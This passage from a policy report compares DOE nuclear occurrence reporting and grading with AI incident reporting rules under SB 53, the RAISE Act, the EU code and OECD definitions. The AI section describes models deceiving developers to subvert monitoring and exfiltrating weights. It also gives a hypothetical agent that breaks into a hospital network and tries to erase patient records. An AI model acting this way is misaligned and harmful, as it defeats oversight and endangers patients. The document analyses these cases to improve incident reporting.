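| Workers use drums without the vented lids that the analysis relies on | Low | Only if it meets another criterion |
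| An engineer finds that the analysis assumed smaller drums | Low | Only if the inventory exceeds the approved hazard category |
| Technicians test the filters late, and they pass | Informational | No criterion |
| The fans break down while nobody needs them | Informational | No criterion |
| A worker overfills a can, and one criticality control is left | High | No criterion |
| No documented criticality control is left | High | No criterion |

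DOE kept the criterion for degraded safety equipment almost unchanged. Equipment that can't function when needed is reportable even if staff follow every fallback step on time. DOE also kept violations of technical safety requirements as a reportable category. These are the latent conditions easiest to check against a written document.

The treatment of criticality is much harder to understand. The subgroup is still called "Nuclear Criticality Safety Control Violations", but its only criterion is that a criticality accident occurs. A site can lose every documented control against a chain reaction and, if no accident follows, have nothing to report under this subgroup. The general subgroup on broken safety requirements doesn't clearly cover the loss either, because its heading excludes criticality and a note sends such events back to the criticality subgroup. DOE might still learn of the loss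 if the control was also a piece of safety equipment, or if managers formally stopped the work.

In 1997, 2011 and 2017, the loss of the last control against a criticality accident was reportable near the top of the scale. The accident itself is a poor event to wait for, because it can kill people nearby and is so rare that a site could lose controls every month for decades without having one.

### Faster written reports and a different database

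The Department of Energy's 2025 order is weaker in some respects but stricter in others. It has no reporting levels, so one set of deadlines applies to every reportable occurrence, and the final report must include any causes and corrective actions that the contractor identified. Under the 2017 order, a failed filter test was Low, so the contractor had ten business days to submit its written notification and could leave out the causes. Under the 2025 order, the contractor has two business days and must include any causes it identified in the final report. However, the deadline for the initial notice is now four hours after categorization instead of two.

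The order is less clear about the deadline for the final report. A table gives 90 calendar days, but the text a page later gives 60, counted from the initial categorization. DOE left both numbers in when it amended the order in October 2025. A careful contractor would work to the 60-day deadline. The table also lists the Facility Representative as approving final reports, but in the text that official reviews them within 14 days, with no procedure for rejecting one.

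Other leftover text suggests that DOE shortened the 2017 order quickly. The exception for late tests refers to a separate criterion "below" that is no longer there. A note on transportation still refers to Group 8, and the definition of initial notification still mentions report levels. None of these leftovers is dangerous alone, but they make it harder to tell which of the larger omissions DOE considered carefully, including the one on criticality.

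The new order also doesn't name ORPS. The 2017 order bars staff from entering classified information in ORPS, while the corresponding passage in the new order refers to the "Issues Management database". The new order doesn't describe that database or specify who can search it. Other DOE sites and the public will lose access to the reports if they stay in a system that only the office and its contractors can read, but much less will change if staff copy them into ORPS.

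DOE gives no reason in the order for the cuts, but its stated objective, to notify DOE about events that could do harm, may explain them. The order omits the 2017 order's second objective, organizational learning. If notification is the only purpose, it makes sense to stop requiring reports of late tests that the equipment passed, since no official needs to act on them that day. Dropping the loss of all criticality controls makes less sense, because an official would surely want to know about it.

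The duty to learn from other sites is also weaker. The 2011 order required program managers to ensure that reports from other organizations reached the people who could use them, whereas the 2025 order requires the heads of local DOE offices to "consider whether" this happens.

There is a reasonable case for a short list, but the office could have lightened the work a good deal without removing Group 10. Its order covers the design and construction of new facilities, whose builders may have little experience with DOE's rules, and 27 criteria are much easier to learn than 70. DOE seems to have wanted quick decisions, since the office must rule on exemption requests within 14 days. A contractor that reports fewer things may also report them better. But the criteria for near misses and management concerns were already among the easiest to comply with, because both were Informational.

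### What would have gone unreported

Past data gives some idea of the effect. In fiscal years 2018 to 2025, the Office of Nuclear Energy accounted for 520 occurrence reports, of which 142 (27%) were in Group 10. That is about 18 of 65 reports a year.

The new order would not necessarily have removed exactly 27% of the reports, because some of the 142 could have met other criteria. A near miss in which a worker also touched a live wire would still be reportable for the contact, and a public concern about a fire might still be reportable as a fire. Criterion 10(1), however, applies only when no other criterion does. Since the 2025 list is mostly a shortened version of the 2017 list, nearly all reports under 10(1) would have met no other criterion on the new list, except where managers had recorded another criterion by mistake or the facts changed later.

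The full reduction could also easily be larger than 27%, because the 378 reports outside Group 10 include some that the other cuts would have removed, such as late tests, minor fires and gaps in safety analyses. Finding the exact figure would require checking all 520 reports against the 27 criteria.

A site may still track an event that meets no criterion in the Department of Energy's 2025 order. The order lets local procedures add learning and reporting requirements, and contractors still have their own systems for tracking problems. A well-run laboratory will probably keep recording near misses and loose pipes. But those records depend on the contractor's own rules, and a contractor that doesn't want to look for such things can now comply with the order without looking.

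The change also takes effect at different times at different sites. Some contractors may have kept using the 2017 criteria for months after August 2025, until their contracts were amended. If the office's report count drops in fiscal year 2026, an analyst would have to check each contract before treating the drop as a sign of safer work.

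## What the reports show and where the grading fails

DOE sites filed 7,462 occurrence reports between October 2017, when contractors began using the 2017 order, and September 2025. In its November 2025 summary, DOE placed 1,964 of them (26.3%) in Group 10. The group included 1,397 management concerns, 558 near misses and 17 matters of public concern. These counts add up to eight more than the group's total, probably because a few reports met two of the criteria.

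| Fiscal year | All reports | Management concerns | Near misses | Group 10 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 814 | 128 | 64 | 23.7% |
| 2019 | 889 | 164 | 64 | 25.6% |
| 2020 | 863 | 178 | 70 | 28.7% |
| 2021 | 903 | 181 | 75 | 28.6% |
| 2022 | 947 | 184 | 74 | 26.9% |
| 2023 | 1,103 | 182 | 78 | 23.8% |
| 2024 | 1,059 | 194 | 67 | 25.1% |
| 2025 | 884 | 186 | 66 | 28.7% |

The figures for the latest year are less settled than those for other years. In January 2026 the Department of Energy put the 2025 total at 917 and the near misses at 69. These figures make the apparent fall from 2024 about a fifth smaller.

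In fiscal years 2022 to 2025, 9.2% of reports were graded High, 57.3% Low and the rest Informational. Personnel safety was the largest group, with 35.9% of reports, followed by Group 10 and then facility status. Sites reported 13 operational emergencies and 24 problems with criticality controls in those four years.

At least two-thirds of the Informational reports must have come from Group 10, because all of that group's criteria are Informational and few reports meet criteria in more than one group. So when a program office lets its sites keep Informational reports in local systems, the reports missing from the central database are probably mostly about near misses and management concerns.

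A single site can also shift the department's total. Reports of degraded safety equipment rose from 195 in 2022 to 266 in 2023, nearly half of that year's increase in all reports. DOE found that the rise coincided with a cluster of faults in a credited fire protection system at one site. By 2025 the number had fallen to 98.

### Keywords and clusters

Every weekday, headquarters staff read the new reports and tag them with keywords from a list of more than 140. Each report gets one keyword for its primary safety concern. The Department of Energy found that the most common keywords among the Group 10 reports were conduct of operations (how people run a facility and follow its procedures), with 536 reports, and near miss, with 524. Equipment degradation came third, with 128.

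Other keywords partly show what went wrong. About 54% of the conduct-of-operations reports involved someone who didn't follow a facility procedure. Of the near misses, 38% involved a subcontractor and 32% involved a personnel error. The subcontractor figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the dangerous work subcontractors do. If they do 60% of the lifting and scaffolding, 38% of the near misses might be a good record.

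The keywords also provide a check on how sites label events. In fiscal year 2025, headquarters gave the near-miss keyword to 71 Group 10 reports, but sites had filed only 66 under the near-miss criterion, so at least five of the 71 had been filed under something else. In 2018, headquarters gave the keyword to only 50 reports, while sites filed 64 under the criterion. Some of these differences must be innocent, since a close call with a forklift could reasonably get a keyword about vehicles instead.

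DOE also used software to group reports with similar wording. Analysts described each group by its most common words, then counted the reports with a similarity score above 0.1 and estimated whether the problem was growing. Reports about falling objects (106) and lifting operations (91) seemed to be increasing. Those about vehicles (108) were decreasing, and those about locking out electrical equipment (120) were stable.

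These trends are rough. DOE acknowledges that no cut-off is perfect and defends 0.1 from experience. It doesn't give an error rate or the yearly counts behind each trend. The groups also overlap. The fire safety and fume hood groups share the words "fire", "alarm" and "smoke", so a laboratory fire could easily count in both. The software compares wording, so a group can also grow when report writers change their vocabulary. The method is useful for finding old reports worth reading, but it's a weak way to measure whether a hazard is getting worse.

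### Seventy near misses a year

Sites reported between 64 and 78 near misses in each of the eight years. A near miss is counted only if somebody notices it and speaks up, the contractor decides that it meets the near-miss criterion, and the site sends the report to ORPS, so the count could stay about the same even if the danger changed. The table shows two imaginary years with made-up percentages.

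| | Year A | Year B |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses that happened | 200 | 400 |
| Share that workers noticed and reported | 70% | 50% |
| Share of those that the contractor called near misses | 70% | 50% |
| Share of those that the site sent to ORPS | 70% | 70% |
| Near misses in ORPS | 69 | 70 |

One year could have twice as many near misses as another but almost the same count, if a smaller share of them were counted. Nobody knows what share is counted, and it could change from year to year as program offices change their rules or managers change their habits.

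Chance also makes the figures hard to interpret. If near misses happen independently at an average of 70 a year, the yearly count will typically vary by about eight in either direction (the square root of 70), which covers the whole range from 64 to 78. A real improvement of 10% would be impossible to distinguish from chance in any single year's figure.

In its November summary, the Department of Energy describes the near misses as "about 70 additional potentially serious injuries a year", a figure better read as a rough minimum.

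The same problem affects comparisons between program offices. Sites under the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE that maintains nuclear weapons, reported 687 management concerns and 208 near misses, or more than three concerns for each near miss. Sites under the cleanup office reported 403 concerns and 220 near misses, or fewer than two for each. Cleanup may involve more demolition and lifting, where things fall and whether anyone gets hurt depends on luck. Or managers at the weapons sites may more often choose "management concern", the label that doesn't appear on the enforcement office's lists.

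In January 2026 the Department of Energy warned readers not to treat differences in the number of reports as signs of performance, and suggested dividing the counts by hours worked or funding. That would adjust for a site's size, but not for a site reporting a smaller share of its near misses.

### How contractors manage their own safety issues

Evaluating the grading requires comparing the grades with the underlying records. DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments did this between fiscal years 2019 and 2023, and the Department of Energy (2024) published the results in April 2024. The assessors visited nine contractors that run high-hazard nuclear facilities and reviewed how they had handled 3,898 safety issues. An issue is a problem that a contractor records in its own tracking system to be corrected. Most issues never become ORPS reports.

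Specialists in fields such as nuclear engineering and fire protection sampled issues from their own field. At least two members of a core team took part in the assessment of every contractor, to keep the judgments consistent. The assessors counted an issue as inadequately managed if the contractor had failed to meet a DOE requirement, a standard it had committed to, or its own procedure.

By that test, contractors had mismanaged 1,024 of the issues (26%). The best contractor had mismanaged 7% and the worst 56%.

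| Field | Inadequately managed | Contractors sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency management | 71% (101 of 143) | 1 |
| Fire protection | 65% (65 of 100) | 1 |
| Hazardous energy control | 37% (73 of 195) | 2 |
| Conduct of operations | 36% (359 of 992) | 6 |
| Engineering | 16% (144 of 920) | 6 |
| Maintenance | 11% (22 of 194) | 2 |

The 26% isn't an estimate for DOE as a whole. All nine contractors run dangerous facilities, the assessors looked at different fields at different sites, and each of the two worst figures comes from a single contractor. A contractor could also fail by breaking its own procedure, so the test was harder on contractors with strict procedures. The result for conduct of operations is better supported, with nearly a thousand issues from six contractors, and it concerns the same kind of problem that ranks first among the Group 10 keywords.

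### A near miss to a death

In one case, an object fell and could have killed someone. The contractor's procedures required a root cause analysis for a near miss to a fatality, but staff put the event in a lower category and looked only for an apparent cause. Two more near misses to fatalities from falling objects followed within three months, and the contractor put both in too low a category as well.

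The assessors concluded that the contractor could have prevented the second and third near misses if it had categorized the first one correctly and analyzed and corrected its causes in time. But they also found that contractors typically took more than a year to document a root cause analysis. At that pace, even if the contractor had chosen the correct category, it would have finished its analysis long after the third object fell. A temporary protection, such as keeping people out from under overhead work, could have helped within three months, but the assessors found that contractors sometimes documented no such measures while they looked for causes.

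The assessors describe another worker, who was hit by a falling object but not seriously hurt. The contractor classified this as an "adverse condition" rather than a "serious adverse condition", although nothing had prevented the worker from standing a few inches closer, where the object would probably have killed him. According to the assessors, contractors often categorized issues by what had happened, even when their procedures called for considering what could have happened.

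Contractors followed their own procedures in categorizing more than 90% of the issues. But six of the nine had rated up to 17% of their issues too low, or had underrated some issues that could have had serious consequences. Some contractors hadn't used their highest category for several years despite having issues that qualified, and six hadn't done a root cause analysis in five years. DOE's local staff, who are supposed to check these decisions, rarely noticed the errors and often agreed with the lower category.

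### Local categories and ORPS levels

These were errors in the contractors' own categories, which are separate from ORPS report levels.

| | Local issue category | ORPS report level |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | The contractor, for each issue | DOE, in advance, for each criterion |
| What it controls | How thoroughly the contractor investigates | How quickly and fully the contractor reports to DOE |
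| How it can go wrong | Staff choose too low a category | Staff choose the wrong criterion or don't report |

The first falling object may have had the right ORPS level, because the 2017 order makes every near miss Informational. The assessors tested the local categories, not the choice of ORPS criteria, so the 17% isn't an error rate for ORPS. Lawrence Livermore did make an error in applying the ORPS criteria when it failed to report the criticality infraction.

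The two scales still affect each other. Several contractors required their most thorough methods only for occurrences that were High in ORPS, so even a near miss that could have killed someone usually didn't qualify. DOE wrote the levels mainly to control reporting, but these contractors used them to decide what to investigate.

The order makes facility managers responsible for determining the causes of reportable occurrences generally, but only High occurrences need a separate final report with any identified causes. According to the Department of Energy, contractors also often misread this reporting rule to mean that they needn't look for the causes of occurrences at the lower two levels. Six of the nine contractors hadn't properly included the duty to determine causes in their own procedures.

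The misreading applies to nearly everything that sites report. The assessors put the Low and Informational share at about 99% for the nine contractors, while the share for all of DOE was roughly 91% in fiscal years 2022 to 2025. The two figures cover different periods and sites, but they are still hard to reconcile because the nine contractors include several of DOE's largest. High occurrences are a small minority under either figure.

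This affects safety equipment. Six contractors had 90 cases in which equipment credited in a safety analysis couldn't do its job and nobody had worked out why in order to prevent a repeat. If the filters in the drum building fail a test and technicians just replace them, the building is safe again for now. But if damp air from a leaking duct ruined the old filters, it will ruin the new ones too.

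Unlike DOE, the Navy's reactor program and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission require causes and corrective actions to be identified for every event that must be reported to their headquarters. The naval program's sites finish 80% of their causal analyses within a day of finding the issue. Its executives also adjust the reporting thresholds over time, so that less serious events get senior attention before they develop into worse ones. DOE's levels are fixed, and it would have to revise its order to change them.

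### Problems that nobody records

The nine contractors each entered between 1,000 and 2,100 issues a year in their tracking systems, at sites with 7,000 to 15,000 people, according to *Significant Strengths and Weaknesses* (Probst, 2024), a presentation of the assessors' findings. A typical commercial nuclear power plant, with 600 to 1,000 staff, identifies about 12,000 issues a year, at least 40 times as many per person as the contractors did.

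Most of that difference probably comes from the threshold for recording, since power plants record even handwritten corrections to work instructions and single departures from a procedure. A plant with 12,000 entries may well be safer than a DOE site with 1,500, because its staff are used to writing things down.

Part of the difference, though, exists because some workers can't easily report issues. The Department of Energy found that people below supervisor level had identified few or none of the issues at five of the nine contractors. One site let workers enter an issue only after several days of training on the software. Three contractors accepted entries only from designated staff, who could filter out a worker's concern before anyone else reviewed it. One of the Hanford contractors, by contrast, rewarded workers for a "Good Catch", and its managers had to contact the worker within seven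 days if the worker asked. Its workers identified a larger share of issues than workers at most other sites.

Staff at four contractors entered hundreds of violations and deficiencies into the system as opportunities for improvement, lessons learned or suggestions, none of which required action. In many of these cases, nobody acted for a long time, if at all. Two contractors left issues in draft for up to a year.

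This evidence concerns local systems, so it doesn't show how many reportable occurrences are missing from ORPS. But ORPS depends on the same workers. If a worker at one of these sites sees a pipe fall onto an empty floor and has no simple way to record it, the contractor may never consider which criterion applies.

### How small events are supposed to add up

A single late test or loose bracket rarely deserves much attention, but several together might show that a program is failing. Under the 2011 order, contractors had to look for such patterns at least once a quarter, using at least the previous twelve months of data and including events too small to report. If they found a recurring problem, they reported the whole set as one Significance Category R occurrence, whatever the grades of the individual events. The report had to list any earlier reports on the problem and include an analysis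 and corrective actions.

The order didn't define how much repetition was enough. In EFCOG's *Categorizing Recurring Events and Conditions*, a worksheet for contractors, the decision has three steps:

1. Are the events similar, for example in their causes?
2. Is the trend getting worse, or is the rate steady but unacceptable?
3. Do the events point to an unacceptable risk, a growing chance of something worse, a wider problem in a program, or the failure of earlier fixes?

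A contractor that answered yes to all three was supposed to consider a Category R report. Suppose technicians in the drum building run four overdue safety tests in one year, and the equipment passes every time. All four due dates were missing from the same maintenance calendar, so the events are similar. One was in the first half of the year and three were in the second, so the trend is getting worse. The next test left off the calendar could be one that the filters would have failed. The contractor would have good reason to report the four together, though none did any harm.

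The second step is well designed because it doesn't require a rising trend. If somebody at a site skips a lockout step every month, the trend is stable and managers may have come to regard it as normal, but the step can still catch the problem. Its weakness is that managers decide what is "unacceptable", and EFCOG calls the final choice a management decision. A contractor that didn't want to file a Category R report could usually find an argument against one.

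The 2017 order has no Category R. A manager can still report a "series of events" as a management concern, but this option covers only matters that meet no other criterion. Each of the four late tests already meets the criterion for late tests, so on a strict reading the series doesn't qualify. Program offices must still review occurrence data for signs of weak performance, but they can't see events that sites keep in local systems.

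The assessors' findings suggest that contractors' own trend analysis doesn't fill the gap. At six of the nine contractors, the Department of Energy identified 25 worsening trends in nuclear safety programs that the contractors had missed or left unresolved. Specialists at these sites mostly left looking for trends to quality assurance staff, who watched for statistically significant increases in the number of issues.

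A purely statistical test is slow when events are rare. If a type of pump averages one failure a quarter, three or more failures in a quarter will happen by chance about 8% of the time. Under the usual 5% threshold, the staff would have to wait for a fourth failure. But an engineer who finds the wrong grease in the first two failed pumps can act without waiting for more failures.

### Other audits and DOE's response

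In 2016, DOE's Inspector General, an independent auditor within the department, found systemic weaknesses in how Los Alamos handled its most significant issues. In a 2022 follow-up, it reviewed all 40 issues that the laboratory had placed in its high-significance category since fiscal year 2017 and found that, with few exceptions, the laboratory had identified and dealt with the causes.

The follow-up offers limited reassurance because it looked only at the top category, so it couldn't find a serious issue that had been put in a lower one. Enterprise Assessments had found that the laboratory's previous contractor put less than 1% of its issues in the top category and wrongly left out some that belonged there. Another 2022 audit by the Inspector General covered lower-category issues at Los Alamos and Savannah River. It examined 18 Enterprise Assessments reports and found that corrective actions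 hadn't fully dealt with the problems in nine of them. According to Enterprise Assessments, the Government Accountability Office published no overall assessment of DOE's issues management between 2016 and the April 2024 review.

DOE has responded mostly with advice. All nine contractors took some corrective action after their individual assessments. The assessors also asked headquarters to clarify in the 2017 order which occurrences need a causal analysis, and to require final reports for Low and Informational occurrences. Contractors would then have time to find the causes, and headquarters could look for patterns in them.

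In May 2024 the Department of Energy (2024) sent sites a summary of the findings. The summary recommended more training, simple methods for finding causes, and a list for senior managers of every issue more than two years old. It didn't repeat the proposed changes to the order or require a written response. The Office of Nuclear Energy's 2025 order requires the final reports that the assessors wanted, but not for near misses.

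## How AI laws and frameworks classify events without harm

A DOE contractor has to report an overfilled can of uranium even if nobody gets hurt. Most AI laws wouldn't require a developer to report a comparable event. These laws list harms, such as deaths and damaged property, and usually require a report only if an event causes one of them. California and the European Union (EU) make a few exceptions, but for different things.

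### The regimes side by side

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train AI models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its definition of a critical safety incident is probably close to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to rewrite their bill using the California text as its base, with a handful of changes to strengthen it, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported. IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, lists the same four items for an incident report under the RAISE Act as California's law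 does.

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. One, in Article 55, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. According to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, providers of these models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and can rely on a code of practice to show compliance. The code's safety chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the deadlines and defines a near miss.

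The second duty, in Article 73, covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists August 2, 2026 as the start date, but in July the EU postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which may delay this one too.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has published definitions that governments can adopt. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines "incidents" as events that cause harm and "hazards" as events that could cause it.

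| Regime | Harmless events covered | Deadline | Recipient | Published? | Graded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | No, only yearly anonymized summaries from 2027 | No |
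| New York RAISE Act | Probably as in California | 72 hours | A state office | Probably as in California | Probably not |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including stolen model weights | 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | No provision for it | No, but deadlines depend on the harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | None | 2 to 15 days | National market surveillance authorities | No provision for it | No, but deadlines depend on the harm |
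| OECD definitions | Anything that could plausibly lead to harm | None | Nobody | Not applicable | Yes, five classes |

### The harmless events that count

Under SB 53, any of these is a critical safety incident:

- Somebody accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
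- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways, one of which is evading its developer's control.

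Only the criterion on deception covers events without harm. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A model that openly ignores a restriction doesn't meet the criterion, however dangerous its action, because it hasn't deceived anybody. A person who disables a control doesn't meet it either. Deception during an ordinary coding test could meet it, because such a test isn't designed to elicit deception.

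The regimes treat stolen model weights very differently. If someone steals a model's weights and nobody has yet come to harm, the theft isn't a critical safety incident that the developer must report in California. The EU code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and its examples include the theft of weights and a model exfiltrating its own weights. A company could argue that a theft without further harm doesn't count, because the AI Act defines a serious incident by four kinds of harm, which don't include a cybersecurity breach, and the code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority in a conflict. But the code lists breaches separately from harm to property, so its drafters probably meant them to count without any other harm.

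SB 53's whistleblower provisions contain a second definition of a critical safety incident, which includes thefts of model weights that cause only property damage. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, so a company can employ someone to manage risks that it never has to report.

### Near misses in the EU code

The EU code defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise." This is much broader than DOE's near-miss criterion. The definition applies regardless of why the harm didn't happen, so it can include an event that a working control stopped. The word "situation" may also cover a weakness that somebody finds before anything happens.

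A near miss doesn't need a report of its own. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it matters in four other ways:

- A developer must consider near misses when it identifies the risks of a model.
- A near miss can be a reason to reassess the developer's safety framework, the document that sets out how the company manages risk.
- It can be a reason to update the Model Report, which explains to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable.
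- If a serious incident happens later, the developer must report any near-miss patterns that seem connected to it.

The AI Office can therefore learn about a near miss through an updated Model Report, which must include a log of what changed and why. But the developer must update the report only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. A developer that sees a near miss as proof that its safeguards work could decide that no update is necessary.

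The pattern requirement is a good idea, but the AI Office receives the near-miss data only after something serious has happened. This is awkward because the code's stated reason for keeping records in advance is that evidence can disappear before a company knows it has a serious incident. DOE's old rule on recurring problems, by contrast, required contractors to look for such patterns every quarter, whether or not anyone had been hurt.

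### The OECD's five classes

The OECD's definitions come closest to a severity scale for events without harm. They sort events by whether harm occurred and by how severe the harm was or could have been.

| Severity | Harm occurred | Harm was plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Injury, disrupted critical infrastructure, violated rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | AI incident | AI hazard |
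| Death, or serious harm of the other kinds | Serious AI incident | Serious AI hazard |
| Disruption that may exceed a community's or society's capacity to cope | AI disaster | Serious AI hazard |

Perset and Aranda explicitly count near misses as hazards. Their hazards also include elements of a system's design, training and operating context, so the category can include latent conditions. An AI hazard can be an "event, circumstance or series of events", so several small problems can together count as one hazard.

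Unlike DOE's fixed Informational level for near misses, this scale reflects how bad the result could have been. An event in which a model nearly causes a death is a serious hazard, while one in which it nearly damages a parked car is an ordinary hazard. But the definition sets no threshold for "plausibly", and AI-related risks in general count as hazards if they could lead to incidents. Somebody could describe a plausible way for almost any weakness in a highly capable model to cause a death, so the serious class could quickly become very large. The scale also doesn't account for how many controls remained, so a harmful command that four working controls would have stopped could get the same class as one that nothing would have stopped.

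The paper leaves each country to decide what "serious" means. This makes the definitions easier to adopt, but national counts would be hard to compare.

### Deadlines and when they start

The EU code has no grades, but its deadlines sort incidents by type:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
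| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

These deadlines seem to be based on how soon the authorities may need to act. They can't be based on severity, since the deadline for a death is twice as long as the one for a stolen model. A failing power grid or a stolen model could cause further harm within days. Investigators may also need time to work out whether a model contributed to a death.

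The starting point of a reporting deadline matters as much as its length. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). DOE's order explicitly rejects starting the clock at such a determination.

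Suppose a developer notices strange log entries on March 1 and concludes on March 20 that its model has been deceiving it. The New York report is due on March 23. The California report is due on April 4 if discovery means reaching that conclusion, but on March 16 if it means noticing the entries. Under the second reading, a slow investigation could make New York's deadline the later of the two, even though New York allows only a fifth as much time.

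The EU code is clearer about uncertain causes. The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. This helps when the harm is obvious and the cause isn't, but it doesn't help with events that caused no harm.

### What a report contains and who can read it

A California report must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report but doesn't have to explain the causes. The EU code, by contrast, requires a final report within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident. That report must include a root cause analysis and identify any safeguards that failed or that the model or its users bypassed. As at DOE, the amount of detail the code requires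 depends on the incident's severity.

Neither regime gives engineers at other companies a way to read the reports. California exempts them from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that state officials may share them with the legislature and the governor, but may redact even those copies to protect trade secrets. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of anonymized, aggregated information. If developers report only two or three incidents in a year, the summary may have to be vague to keep the developers anonymous.

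Under the EU code, a developer should consider near misses involving similar models, which could include competitors' models. But the code's reporting commitment doesn't give competitors a channel for telling the developer about those near misses. The AI Office could pass on the information, and under the code developers must consider anything relevant that the office sends them.

### Two hypothetical events

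In the first hypothetical event, a developer uses a system that monitors its AI agents' activity on the company's network and alerts staff to anything suspicious. An engineer switches it off for an update and forgets to switch it back on. A colleague notices a week later. The company knows of no misuse during that week, but the system that would have detected it wasn't running.

In the second, an agent assigned to delete old test files finds a password for a hospital's network. It logs in without permission and sends a command to erase all patient records and their backups. No control stops the agent, but the command contains a typo and deletes nothing.

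| Regime | Monitor off for a week | Failed deletion |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No report | No report, unless the agent also deceived its developer and this showed a greater catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably no report | Probably as in California |
| EU code of practice | No incident report, but perhaps an updated Model Report | Report within 5 days if the break-in is a serious cybersecurity breach |
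| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No report | No report |
| OECD definitions | AI hazard, perhaps serious; no duty to report | Serious AI hazard; no duty to report |

SB 53 may still apply to the week without monitoring. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish and follow a safety framework that addresses the risk of a model used inside the company getting around oversight. If this company's framework promises continuous monitoring, the lapse violates it, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company doesn't have to report the lapse, so the attorney general might never learn of it. The company must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and could mention the monitor there.

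Under the EU code, a company may have reason to reassess its framework if its safeguards have become materially less effective. The reassessment must cover any failure to follow the framework and the reasons for it. The AI Office receives updates to the framework, but the code doesn't clearly require the company to send it the reassessment. By the time the company writes the reassessment, the monitor is running again, and the company may conclude that the framework doesn't need to change.

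The Model Report could handle a switched-off monitor better, because it must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for the model's safety would no longer hold. If the company has written that its case depends on the monitor, switching the monitor off meets one of those conditions and is a reason to update the report. This list is the closest equivalent in the AI rules to a DOE facility's written list of controls. But the company writes the conditions itself, and it would have less to report if it made them vaguer.

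How the EU rules classify the failed deletion depends on how far the agent got. It had already broken into the hospital's network, so the company may have a serious cybersecurity breach to report even though the records survived. If the network had been down and the login had failed, the same behavior would only have been a near miss, which the company could handle within its own risk assessment.

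If the typing error hadn't saved the records, the deadline could have been two days. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists the permanent loss of patient data as a sign that a disruption of infrastructure is irreversible. The guidance is for high-risk systems, but the code uses the same wording on infrastructure.

Under California's law, even a successful deletion would be reportable only if a patient died or was injured as a result, if the damage came from a catastrophic risk, or if the agent had deceived the company in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger wouldn't make other deletions reportable, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

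Article 73 covers neither event, because neither caused one of the listed harms. The Commission's draft states that the AI Act contains no duty to report mere "incidents". It gives misclassifications and unexpected system behavior as examples of incidents or malfunctions, which must be reported only if they lead to serious harm.

### Proposals to report more

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the reporting of harmless events as one of several choices a government has to make. Its framework has seven dimensions: the policy goal, who submits and receives reports, the type of incident, how far the risk has materialized, enforcement, anonymity, and what happens after a report. The paper compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considers near-miss reporting, mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels for the United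 States.

California's SB 53 uses a different threshold for each type of incident, so a deception can count without harm but a theft can't. Classifying how far a risk has materialized separately from the type of incident avoids this problem, because legislators could decide whether to include near misses and then apply that decision to thefts, deceptions and loss of control alike.

Other proposals concern what a report should record. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes adding a severity field to incident databases. The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria, and the seven mandatory ones include the type of harm and the severity of the impact. A field for actual impact works badly for near misses. The hospital deletion, for example, had almost no impact, so it might get the same entry as a harmless software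 glitch. A second field for the worst plausible result would distinguish the two.

DOE's system doesn't seem to have influenced the definitions now in use. SB 53 doesn't mention it. Perset and Aranda base their definition of a serious incident on the EU's law, which was then a draft, and their definition of a disaster on United Nations and Red Cross definitions.

### The objections

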